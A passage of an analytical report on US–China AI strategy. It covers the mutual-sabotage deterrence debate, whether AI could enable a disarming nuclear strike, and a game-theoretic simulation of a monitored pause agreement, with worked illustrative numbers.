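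Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. Rivals could reserve it for the most dangerous methods, which would push the state towards safer ones. Suppose a safer but slower method is worth 4 to the state and rivals leave it alone. The state then prefers it to the dangerous method once *k* exceeds 40 percent, so it takes a weaker threat to change how a state develops AI than to make it give up. They add that a state that protects its project against attack would have less to spend on research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

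### Seeing the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They consider it the most plausible route to dominance and a plausible route to losing control. In their view, a fleet of AI systems designing its own successors would clearly justify disruption.

MIRI argues that this red line comes too late and would be hard to detect. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify a response. A model trained to write software also becomes better at AI research, whether or not its developers intend this. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge this progress from outside, when even developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do. Later refinements can also add abilities that did not show up in tests during training.

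Time matters as well. The response window is the time a state has to act between finding a rival's secret advance and that advance becoming decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, whereas David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks. Suppose a rival needs two months on average to discover a recursion, with a constant chance of discovery at every moment, and one more month to act. If the recursion takes *T* months, the chance of stopping it in time is at most

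1 − exp(−(*T* − 1)/2).

This is 92 percent for a recursion of six months, 63 percent for three, and zero for one month or less. With a three-month recursion, the developer in the example would go ahead even if its rival were certain to act and the sabotage never failed.

Better monitoring would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. The state could make some other threat until its rival let inspectors in, but MIRI thinks this kind of blackmail has no precedent.

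AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that states may also mistake normal activity for a threat and carry out needless sabotage. For illustration, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is running a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies would detect 90 percent of such projects but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of cases where there is none. Only about a third of alarms would be correct.

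False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they punish restraint. If a state that holds back still faces a chance *f* of sabotage, with the same loss *R*, the threat deters it only if

*k* > (*G* + *fR*)/(*G* + *R*).

With *f* at 10 percent, the threshold rises from 67 to 70 percent. If a rival sabotages all states whether or not they comply, *f* equals *k* and the condition can never hold. A threat of sabotage must therefore come with a believable promise not to sabotage a state that complies.

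Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work but deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that line. Governments could start with a loose threshold and clarify it through talks. However, an attack that brings down a power grid is obvious once it happens, while a forbidden AI project may not be, and uncertainty about whether a violation has occurred is a bigger problem for deterrence than uncertainty about the penalty.

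### From mutual sabotage to cooperation

The developer's inequality takes the saboteur's behaviour as given. Root models it as a choice, in a series of games between the United States and China. The first is the single-round prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage. These payoffs, chosen for illustration, have that structure:

| | B leaves A alone | B sabotages A |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B alone** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
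| **A sabotages B** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and end with a payoff of 1. Unlike in MAIM, the threat of sabotage gives neither state a reason to be cautious, because each sabotages a cautious rival as readily as a reckless one. MIRI's essay describes something similar in tabletop exercises, where the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly and both programmes continued more slowly.

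The result depends on sabotage doing little harm to the attacker. If attacking a cooperative rival also caused the attacker losses of more than 1, for example through lost trade or retaliation, mutual restraint would become an equilibrium.

Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, which make the rivalry less stable. Suppose the first state to get such a weapon gains 10 and the other loses 10. Each has an even chance of being first if neither or both sabotage, but a state that sabotages alone has an 80 percent chance. This raises the benefit of sabotage from 1 to 7, so the small costs that could have kept the peace are no longer enough.

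Root then repeats the game. Repetition often helps cooperation because each side can punish the other later, as it did in the RAND game of Abraham and colleagues. In Root's series, it makes competition worse. This can happen if the weapon protects its owner from punishment. In the illustration without weapons, restraint can last if there is at least a 25 percent chance of another round. Suppose instead that a state that gets the weapon first can collect 5 in every later round, while one that fails gets 1. With an 80 percent chance of success, sabotage yields an average of 4.2 per later round, compared with 4 from restraint, so sabotage becomes more attractive as the expected number of later rounds grows.

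Root next adds preemptive strikes, which a state may launch because it fears its rival will strike first. If a state would lose 4 by striking first and 10 if its rival did, it should strike if it thinks the chance of a rival's strike is above 40 percent. If a wonder weapon raised the loss from a rival's strike to 20, the threshold would fall to 20 percent. Each side may know that the other reasons this way, which makes both more afraid.

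Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only in the last version, in which risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation accumulate over time. In the illustration, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint if sabotage by either state adds a shared loss of more than 1 to the original game, or more than 7 to the game with wonder weapons. Mutual sabotage remains an equilibrium in both cases, so the states would still need to trust each other.

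This conclusion depends on what the states do when they cooperate. If they merely stop sabotaging each other, both AI programmes advance at full speed, and the risk of misalignment might grow faster than it would under mutual sabotage. That would make the shared risk a reason for sabotage. The risk favours cooperation only if the states also agree to limit the dangerous work.

### Whether the response would stay limited

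Critics of MAIM also doubt that governments could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates objections that he and his RAND colleagues had made. They argued that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also block the attack. Each side would grow more paranoid as it watched the other, producing what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

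Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI programmes easier to sabotage because frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground, most labs have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Part of the disagreement is over how much a saboteur has to disrupt. If each attack on a site has an independent 90 percent chance of success, a saboteur succeeds 81 percent of the time when it must disable two sites, but only 35 percent of the time when it must disable ten. MAIM is therefore more plausible against one exceptional project than against a country's whole AI sector.

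The steps on the escalation ladder carry different risks of war. Suppose the risk is 1 percent for covert interference, 5 percent for an open cyberattack and 20 percent for a missile strike, and each of the first two has an even chance of stopping the project. A saboteur who is willing to try all three in order, stopping once one works, accepts about an 8 percent risk of war. If better computer security makes the first two useless, only the missile strike is left, and the risk rises to 20 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect this problem to grow, because a project with many capable AI systems could use them to find and fix its own weaknesses.

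Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison shows that states will attack a programme they fear, but not that they would risk attacking a nuclear power's programme. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, governments will come to regard a bid for it as the real act of aggression.

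The critics and defenders also disagree about attribution. Wildeford doubts the analogy with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and he and Oscar Delaney argued that sabotage would be less reliable than nuclear retaliation and harder to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by stopping projects rather than by retaliating, so a developer may hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible. This holds in the inequality, where *k* does not depend on the saboteur's identity. But they also want early sabotage to signal that a state has crossed a line. Covert sabotage cannot send that signal if it looks like a technical fault, and sabotage that is easy to recognise invites retaliation.

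More broadly, they reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Even without a written doctrine, states will spy on a rival's AI programme if they fear it, and may attack it. Russia, for instance, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. On this view, agreed steps and inspections can only improve on an unplanned confrontation. Rehman and colleagues would answer that a standing threat makes each side more suspicious. Settling the disagreement would require a model that compares the risk of war with and without the doctrine, and neither camp estimates either risk.

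### Restraint based on trust

Like MAIM, Katzke and Futerman start from the fear that one state will gain a decisive advantage, but they put less weight on force. They argue that the case for racing is self-defeating, because if superintelligence would let its owner overpower every rival, those rivals have reason to attack before it is ready. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the danger, if it kept the project secret, or if the race were so close that rivals still hoped to win. But rivals that did not understand the danger would not be racing, a project that large is unlikely to stay secret, and a close race would leave no time for safety. Spying does not remove the problem, because rivals would keep pace if they could steal the technology and might attack if they could not.

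They model the choice as a "trust dilemma", another name for the coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so even poor verification could be enough. The threshold is this low because 10 is so much larger than 2. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

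Another of their examples shows why a state might race anyway. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. Sabotage or verification that cut China's chance below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even with the technology just as dangerous. The threat of sabotage can therefore help a state hold back by reassuring it that its rival is less likely to build superintelligence.

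Researchers disagree about whether states could verify such a deal. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to see a state's secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. They acknowledge that such a project could become harder to detect if developers learned to train the system across many smaller sites or with much less computing power.

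### Protecting AI programmes from attack

Karl Mueller's chapter in the same collection looks at the problem from the side of the state that fears an attack. He groups the ways to avert one into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance or rewards. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by stopping a programme, has a 60 percent chance of success, and expects retaliation to cost it 4. It expects to gain 2, so it attacks. The target can change that by:

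- protecting the programme until the chance of success is below 40 percent
- raising the expected cost of retaliation above 6
- reassuring the attacker until it would gain less than 6.7 by stopping the programme

Retaliation is the least dependable of these against covert sabotage. If the target can identify the attacker only half the time, its retaliation has to inflict a loss of 12 for the attacker's expected loss to be 6.

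Protecting AI projects from attack conflicts directly with MAIM, under which states should not harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation. If an attack has less than a 40 percent chance of success, *k* must also be below 40 percent, far short of the two-thirds needed to deter the developer in the earlier example. Protection that prevents an attack would also let a reckless developer continue.

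Mazarr prefers protection to threats of sabotage. He points out that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM rests on each side's readiness to attack first. His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines mutual promises not to attack AI programmes with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and defences throughout society. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI sector more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it.

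The choice between these strategies depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one state could dominate. Each advance would then offer a modest prize, and a state that fell behind could recover. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to put one state far ahead. If they are right, a well-protected rival could become dominant, and Mazarr's promises of restraint would face the commitment problem.

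Mueller adds that China might not want to sabotage American AI. It could let the United States reach AGI first, copy the results and try to apply them better. Sabotage would then destroy research that China hoped to steal. American developers would have little to fear from MAIM in that case, but the danger of preventive war would also be lower.

### How long deterrence could last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study but would probably be temporary. Sabotage can hold back the largest projects, but chips and algorithms keep improving elsewhere, so a developer may eventually be able to pass today's frontier without a giant data centre, leaving no obvious target. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this, since they present MAIM as a way to gain some years to build a more verifiable system.

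Knowing when sabotage will stop working creates a separate danger, because a state that expects to lose its ability to stop a rival has a reason to use it early, as in preventive war. If *k* starts at 81 percent and falls by five percentage points a year, it drops below two-thirds in about three years.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables show how deterrence might change the incentive to race. Proponents of racing assume that a state gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Because racing is dangerous and may not bring dominance, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 4 to 3 and the 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet a state with any doubt that its rival would hold back would still do slightly better by racing, since racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if it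 races. If a lone racer also expected to lose 1 to sabotage, a state would do better to hold back once it was more than 50 percent sure that its rival would too. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the example shows that a fairly weak threat could matter when the gain from racing is already in doubt.

Deterrence by threat of sabotage requires each government to believe that its rivals fear superintelligence enough to act against its development. A government that does not understand this may cross a red line without knowing it exists. The effect on safety is also uncertain. A delay would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI, but states under mutual threat might train their systems to outwit and overpower an adversary, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say which effect would be larger,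 or whether deterrence would carry a higher risk of nuclear escalation than the race it was meant to prevent.

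## Calculations of whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival

In the bargaining models, the damage a nuclear war would do can keep the peace during a large shift in power, but only while the victim of an attack could still retaliate. Any model of AI and war therefore has to include an assumption about whether AI could take that ability away.

James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues uses North Korea to show why it matters whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. The weaker side can always raise the bid by risking nuclear escalation, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as which is stronger. An AI lead that brought only faster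 growth or better conventional weapons would not change this.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If the rival has 100 launchers, and the attacker finds and destroys each one independently with probability *p*, the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 5 | 0.6% |
| **99%** | 1 | 37% |
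| **99.9%** | 0.1 | 90% |

For a 99 percent chance of complete success, *p* would have to be 99.99 percent.

The attacker has to find each launcher as well as hit it, and missiles have become much better at hitting. Inside Science reports a case study by the political scientist Keir Lieber in which submarine-launched missiles destroy a hardened target 80 percent of the time, up from less than 10 percent in 1985. If failures are independent, firing four such missiles at each of 100 silos gives an 85 percent chance of destroying them all. But extra missiles do not help against a launcher that the attacker has not found. If the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying them all is at most 0.6 percent.

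In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making it harder for states to protect their arsenals and to hide them. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capability, meaning its ability to attack an enemy's weapons rather than its cities, and avoid reducing its own arsenal.

Missile defence reduces how effective the first strike has to be. If *p* is 95 percent and each surviving launcher fires one warhead, a defence that stops 90 percent of those warheads raises the chance that none gets through from 0.6 percent to 61 percent.

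All these figures apply only if the launchers' fates are independent. Suppose the attacker also has a 20 percent chance of disabling the whole force through a single command network. The chance that no launcher can fire then rises from 0.6 percent to about 20 percent, and doubling the force to 200 launchers would hardly reduce it. If one event decided every launcher's fate, a 95 percent chance of disabling each launcher would also be a 95 percent chance of disabling all of them. An estimate of *p* is therefore of little use for judging the danger without an estimate of how far the launchers share weaknesses.

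The attacker can also have a shared weakness. If *p* is 99.9 percent when its targeting software works, but the software has a 10 percent chance of failing altogether, the attacker's chance of complete success falls from 90 to 81 percent.

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, identify the command network as a weakness that land-based missiles, submarines and bombers could all share. In the 1990s the US Defense Department discovered an electronic backdoor through which outsiders could have sent launch orders to US missile submarines. But a state cannot reliably test a cyberattack on a rival's command network in peacetime, so Fetter and Sankaran doubt that the ability to launch one would tempt a state into a preventive nuclear strike. A state that had already decided to attack might still use one.

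Fearon adds that an attacker could disable a command network only temporarily, so it would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Submarines may also have standing instructions for when they lose contact, such as the British prime minister's "letters of last resort". A successful cyberattack would mainly give the attacker more time to hunt for the weapons.

### Finding mobile missiles

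In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), the Chinese arms control specialist Li Bin assessed whether a proposed American system of radar satellites could follow China's truck-mounted DF-31 missiles. He doubted that it could track them persistently, but he still did not consider the missiles certain to survive, because the American arsenal was so large.

Satellites have improved greatly since then, but their cameras still need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together for only about 30 percent of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked the weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once in only 64 hours of 2021. Radar works at night and through cloud, but a 2007 design from the Congressional Budget Office would have needed 88 satellites, at about $1 billion each, to watch a given area 75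 percent of the time at a resolution of one metre.

Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, but each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the 2007 satellites. Matching one large satellite would therefore take about 100 small ones, costing $0.5–1 billion in total. Small satellites save much less per square kilometre than per satellite, although a hundred of them would pass over any given place more often. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could provide persistent coverage.

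Software must then pick out the launchers in the images. An algorithm that mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01 percent of the time could still produce about 100 false targets for each real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. If the attacker could narrow this to 100,000 per launcher, there would be ten false targets for each real one. Against 100 launchers, the attacker would then need at least 1,000 extra warheads to hit all the false targets. Checking each target a second time could remove many of the mistakes, but a decoy good enough to pass the first check might also pass the second.

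The defender can also make launchers look like ordinary traffic. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile carrier that looked like an articulated lorry, of which there were hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads.

Fetter and Sankaran also describe a US Air Force experiment with AI target recognition. The system was trained on images of a single missile taken at an angle. On images of several missiles taken from nearly overhead, it was right 25 percent of the time while reporting a success rate of 90 percent. An attacker who believed the 90 percent figure would expect a 35 percent chance of finding all ten of a rival's launchers, but at 25 percent the chance is about one in a million.

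AI has improved enormously since this 2021 experiment, so the 25 percent figure is a poor guide to what a current system could do. Testing is still difficult because a rival may keep its best decoys and jamming hidden until a war. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot missile defence failed at first because incoming Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused its tracking software. Engineers needed eleven software changes to make it work, and a nuclear attacker would not have time to make any.

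### Finding submarines

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a quantum sensor that reliably detects a submarine's magnetic field from five kilometres away, well beyond today's technology. Watching the whole patrol area continuously would still take millions of floating sensors. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones, roughly the number of commercial aircraft in flight at any moment, or 100,000 underwater drones, roughly the number of ships at sea.

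A daily scan would also leave the attacker with outdated positions. A submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere within about nine kilometres after an hour and 111 kilometres after twelve. In Pimpale's longer essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a one-megaton depth charge destroys a submarine within 2.25 miles. At that radius, an attacker would need about seven such weapons to cover the area after one hour and more than 900 after twelve. The drones would therefore have to keep following each submarine after finding it.

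Specialists disagree about how well satellites could detect submarines. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests that radar satellites could detect submarines' wakes, and that satellites with lasers could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran argue that only a shallow, fast submarine raises waves big enough for radar to detect, and then only if the satellite's operators already know where to look. They say a submarine travelling at five knots and a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves, so better software would have no signal to analyse.

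China's submarines may be easier to find than America's because they stay in protected waters near the coast. An American attacker would know roughly where to search, but would have to search waters that the Chinese navy defends.

### How much retaliation is enough

The table gives the chance of a perfect strike, but a state might attack without one. Let *S* be the chance that the strike prevents all retaliation, *G* the gain from disarming the rival and *L* the loss from retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if

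*G* > (1 − *S*)*L*.

*S* has to exceed 99 percent if the damage from retaliation would be 100 times what the attacker hopes to gain, and 90 percent if it would be ten times as much.

China relied on this kind of uncertainty for decades. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) builds a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and applies it to a hypothetical Soviet attack on China in 1984 and hypothetical American attacks in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Wu infers that China needs very little to feel that it has an effective deterrent. His *Certainty of Uncertainty* calls the policy "first strike uncertainty", which means that the attacker must never be confident of complete success, though the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter an attack.

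The absence of an attack on China in those years is weak evidence for how much is enough to deter one, since neither superpower may have wanted to attack. Wu's model also covers dates before modern AI. But if he is right, better detection could weaken China's deterrent considerably without making an attack attractive. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, attributes a similar view to deterrence optimists, who hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

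China seems to want a larger nuclear force, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. But many of the new missiles are in silos, whose positions a rival can find in advance. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* therefore considers China's force much more vulnerable than its size suggests.

### What an AI lead could add

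Pimpale makes the most detailed recent case that AI could enable a disarming strike. His argument is mainly about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defending against missiles is a losing investment. He expects AI to do most of the design, testing and paperwork behind military hardware by the mid-2030s, and to cut the hardware's cost by a factor of ten. A state with a large AI lead could then afford satellites, underwater drones and interceptors on a scale its rival could not match.

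Pimpale's own numbers show how demanding this is. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only bring it down to the price of the missile. In the accounts he gives for two rocket companies, research and overheads make up 49 to 69 percent of spending. If AI eliminated these expenses, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require AI to reduce the remaining production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks this is possible because the price of parts includes design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

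The longer essay's scenario has about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The United States now has 44 interceptors, all on the ground, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit, while a single submarine can carry hundreds of warheads. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, explains that orbital defences have to be so large because most interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. It estimates that stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At that ratio, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, or fewer if the missiles were faster.

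The scenario Pimpale considers most feasible is a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. Only the few submarines at sea would be hard to find. If there were four, and the attacker had a 90 percent chance of destroying each, it would have a 66 percent chance of destroying them all. Missiles fired from near the coast could reach the other targets in under ten minutes, but he thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

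A leak would ruin a plan for a premeditated strike, because the rival would disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea. Such a strike is also most feasible when leaders have the least reason to attack. Fearon sees few circumstances in which a government would think it worth the risk. He worries more about mutual fear in a crisis, when the rival's forces are likely to be on alert and harder to find.

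Pimpale calls his analysis qualitative, and his time estimates are judgments. He thinks a state with a sufficient AI lead could make submarines easy enough to locate in two to four years and be ready to strike in two to five. AI agents could already complete day-long software tasks by late 2026, so the mid-2030s may be a cautious estimate of when the AI itself will be ready, but the state would still have to build and launch the hardware. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not do this before China responded, because China could use its own AI industry to strengthen its forces. Russia, which has almost no AI industry, would be in more danger.

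### Fearon's and Geist's case against

Fearon argues that AGI could end mutual vulnerability only by providing either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. He expects neither, even from superintelligence, as long as the rival arranges its forces to survive an attack.

His first reason is that nobody could test the strike, so nobody could reliably estimate its chance of success. It would require thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people to all work on the first attempt. To be 95 percent confident that a system works at least 99.9 percent of the time, an engineer would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Simulations can replace some trials, but they rely on assumptions about the enemy that only a war could check.

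Random movement is another obstacle. Suppose a state moves each of 100 launchers among its own 20 shelters, choosing the shelter at random and in secret. No AI, however intelligent, could guess the right shelter more than one time in 20 without information about the move. An attacker that could not see the moves would have to hit all 2,000 shelters to be sure of destroying every launcher. AI could help the attacker observe the moves, but the defender could send decoys to the empty shelters.

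The defender can also change how it delivers its weapons. Fearon mentions smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities, hiding them on the seabed, and using Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. If AI made it possible to track submarines throughout the oceans, the United States could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal, where enemy ships cannot follow. Some of these responses would be dangerous, and Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would also bring risks.

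To find every launcher, an attacker has to combine reports from many sensors and work out which of them refer to the same object. Edward Geist argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Fearon draws on, that this kind of problem can become intractable for any computer when information is missing. He adds that a defender can make it arbitrarily harder by using decoys. With ten similar vehicles and two sets of images, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the vehicles across the sets. A third set raises the number to about 13 trillion.

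Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, and no matching would be needed if a satellite kept a launcher in continuous view. Geist's argument is therefore strongest where the defender can create confusion cheaply. But an approximate answer may not be enough for a disarming strike, since correctly locating 99 of 100 launchers would still leave one that can retaliate.

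### Replies, and the danger of false belief

Past cases give some reason to doubt that hidden forces will stay hidden. According to Pimpale, the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very well during much of the Cold War, using underwater microphones, attack submarines and intercepted communications. CSIS points to Israel's recent campaign against Iran's missile force and Ukraine's recent attacks on Russian strategic bombers. Neither operation disarmed its target completely. Fearon draws a different lesson from the Ukrainian operation, which used drones smuggled deep into Russia. A state that had lost its missiles, Fearon argues, might deliver nuclear weapons in the same way.

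The countermeasures Fearon describes also take time, and a state with better AI might overcome each one faster than its rival could introduce the next. A temporary advantage would be enough to disarm the rival if the leader used it. Fearon replies that the leader also has to build factories and weapons and train crews to put its ideas into practice, which would delay it and give the rival some warning.

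The most serious reply, from Karl Mueller, is that leaders may believe a disarming strike is possible, and act on that belief, even if it is not. Suppose an American or Chinese leader in a crisis expects an enemy first strike and enemy retaliation to do equal damage. If the leader's advisers put the chance of retaliation against their country's first strike at 10 percent, striking first seems better once an enemy attack looks more than 10 percent likely. If the true chance of retaliation is 80 percent, the leader should wait unless an enemy attack is more than 80 percent likely. An AI system that overstated its accuracy, as the Air Force's did, could cause this kind of mistake.

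The state that fears a disarming strike can make a similar mistake. Fetter and Sankaran describe how an adversary could disable one part of a rival's missile defence or command system and then claim, perhaps falsely, that it could disable the rest. Leaders who believed this might take dangerous countermeasures even if their weapons still worked.

Pimpale thinks that even before anyone had built the new weapons, states would begin to enlarge their arsenals, give leaders less time to decide, and rely more on launching as soon as they detected an attack. If a government had one serious false alarm every ten years, and its new procedures raised the chance of launching in response from 1 to 10 percent, its annual risk of starting a nuclear war by accident would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, even if its rival could never have disarmed it.

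## Calibrated simulations of an agreement to pause

If the United States and China both stopped advancing AI, neither would have to fear that the other was about to pull ahead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends such an agreement, called Plan A. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its AI chips, and inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres. AI research would be public.

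An agreement to pause AI development holds only if each country can respond in time when the other secretly resumes work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines a simulation of AI progress with a game-theoretic model of two governments to estimate how long each would have to respond.

### A leader and a follower

The simulation extends the takeoff model that Gan used to study competing labs. In that model, computing power doubles every six months. A lab needs four times as much computing power to double its pace of research, so the pace doubles every year.

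The hazard rate combines the danger of using a model of a given capability, which accumulates each month, and the danger of training a stronger model, which accumulates with each gain in capability. Safety research lowers both, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. During a pause, the danger from training stops, and the danger from existing models shrinks as safety knowledge grows.

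The second country starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it copies what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so the follower needs longer than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs is

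ln(1 + *u*)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. Gan sets the catch-up time at 12 months, which is also the longest the leader can pause alone without losing its lead.

If both countries race at full speed, the simulated chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29 percent if only the leader pauses and 27 percent if both do. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent. But these figures assume that the first country to finish its programme also ends the danger from the other's. If the follower's programme runs to completion, the risk is 79 percent even with a 24-month joint pause.

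### The price of deterring a breach

In the game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both states race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. If monitoring exposes a secret advance early enough, the other state can restart its programme, which returns both to the race.

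Gan values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and assumes that each state expects half of that control unless one cheats successfully. Survival with half of the control is therefore worth 3. A joint pause has a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and subtracts 0.2 from each state's payoff, leaving 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A race has a 40 percent risk and subtracts 0.8, leaving 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. If one state cheats successfully, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6, so without monitoring the states face a prisoner's dilemma.

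Cheating therefore gains a state 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if the other side finds out in time. The threat of discovery deters a state if the chance of timely detection is at least

0.7/(0.7 + 1.5) = 32 percent.

Comparisons like this are central to the theory of inspection games. In the simplest of these, one side decides whether to make a costly check while the other decides whether to cheat. If the inspector always checked, the other side would never cheat and the checks would be wasted, but if it never checked, the other side always would. The inspector therefore checks at random, just often enough to make cheating unattractive. In Gan's version, the states fix and pay for the monitoring beforehand, so neither can save money later by skipping inspections. The monitoring also never raises a false alarm, which makes the problem easier than in practice.

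Detection must also come early enough for the other state to respond. Gan's response window starts when the secret advance begins, not when it is discovered, and ends at the last moment the other state could restart in time. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). To reach 32 percent, *mw* must be at least 0.383. If the window is half as long, monitoring must therefore produce findings at twice the rate.

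Monitoring that produces *m* findings a month lowers each state's payoff by 27*m*. Neither state will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by pausing together instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest window in which monitoring at that rate can deter cheating is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

Monitoring that only just deters a secret advance provides weak security, because it would still miss the advance, or find it too late, 68 percent of the time. A government that feared for its independence might insist that a breach have no more than a 10 percent chance of success. With a 12-month window, that would require a detection rate of about 0.19 per month. Monitoring at that rate would reduce each state's payoff by 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement.

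### Why the window shrinks

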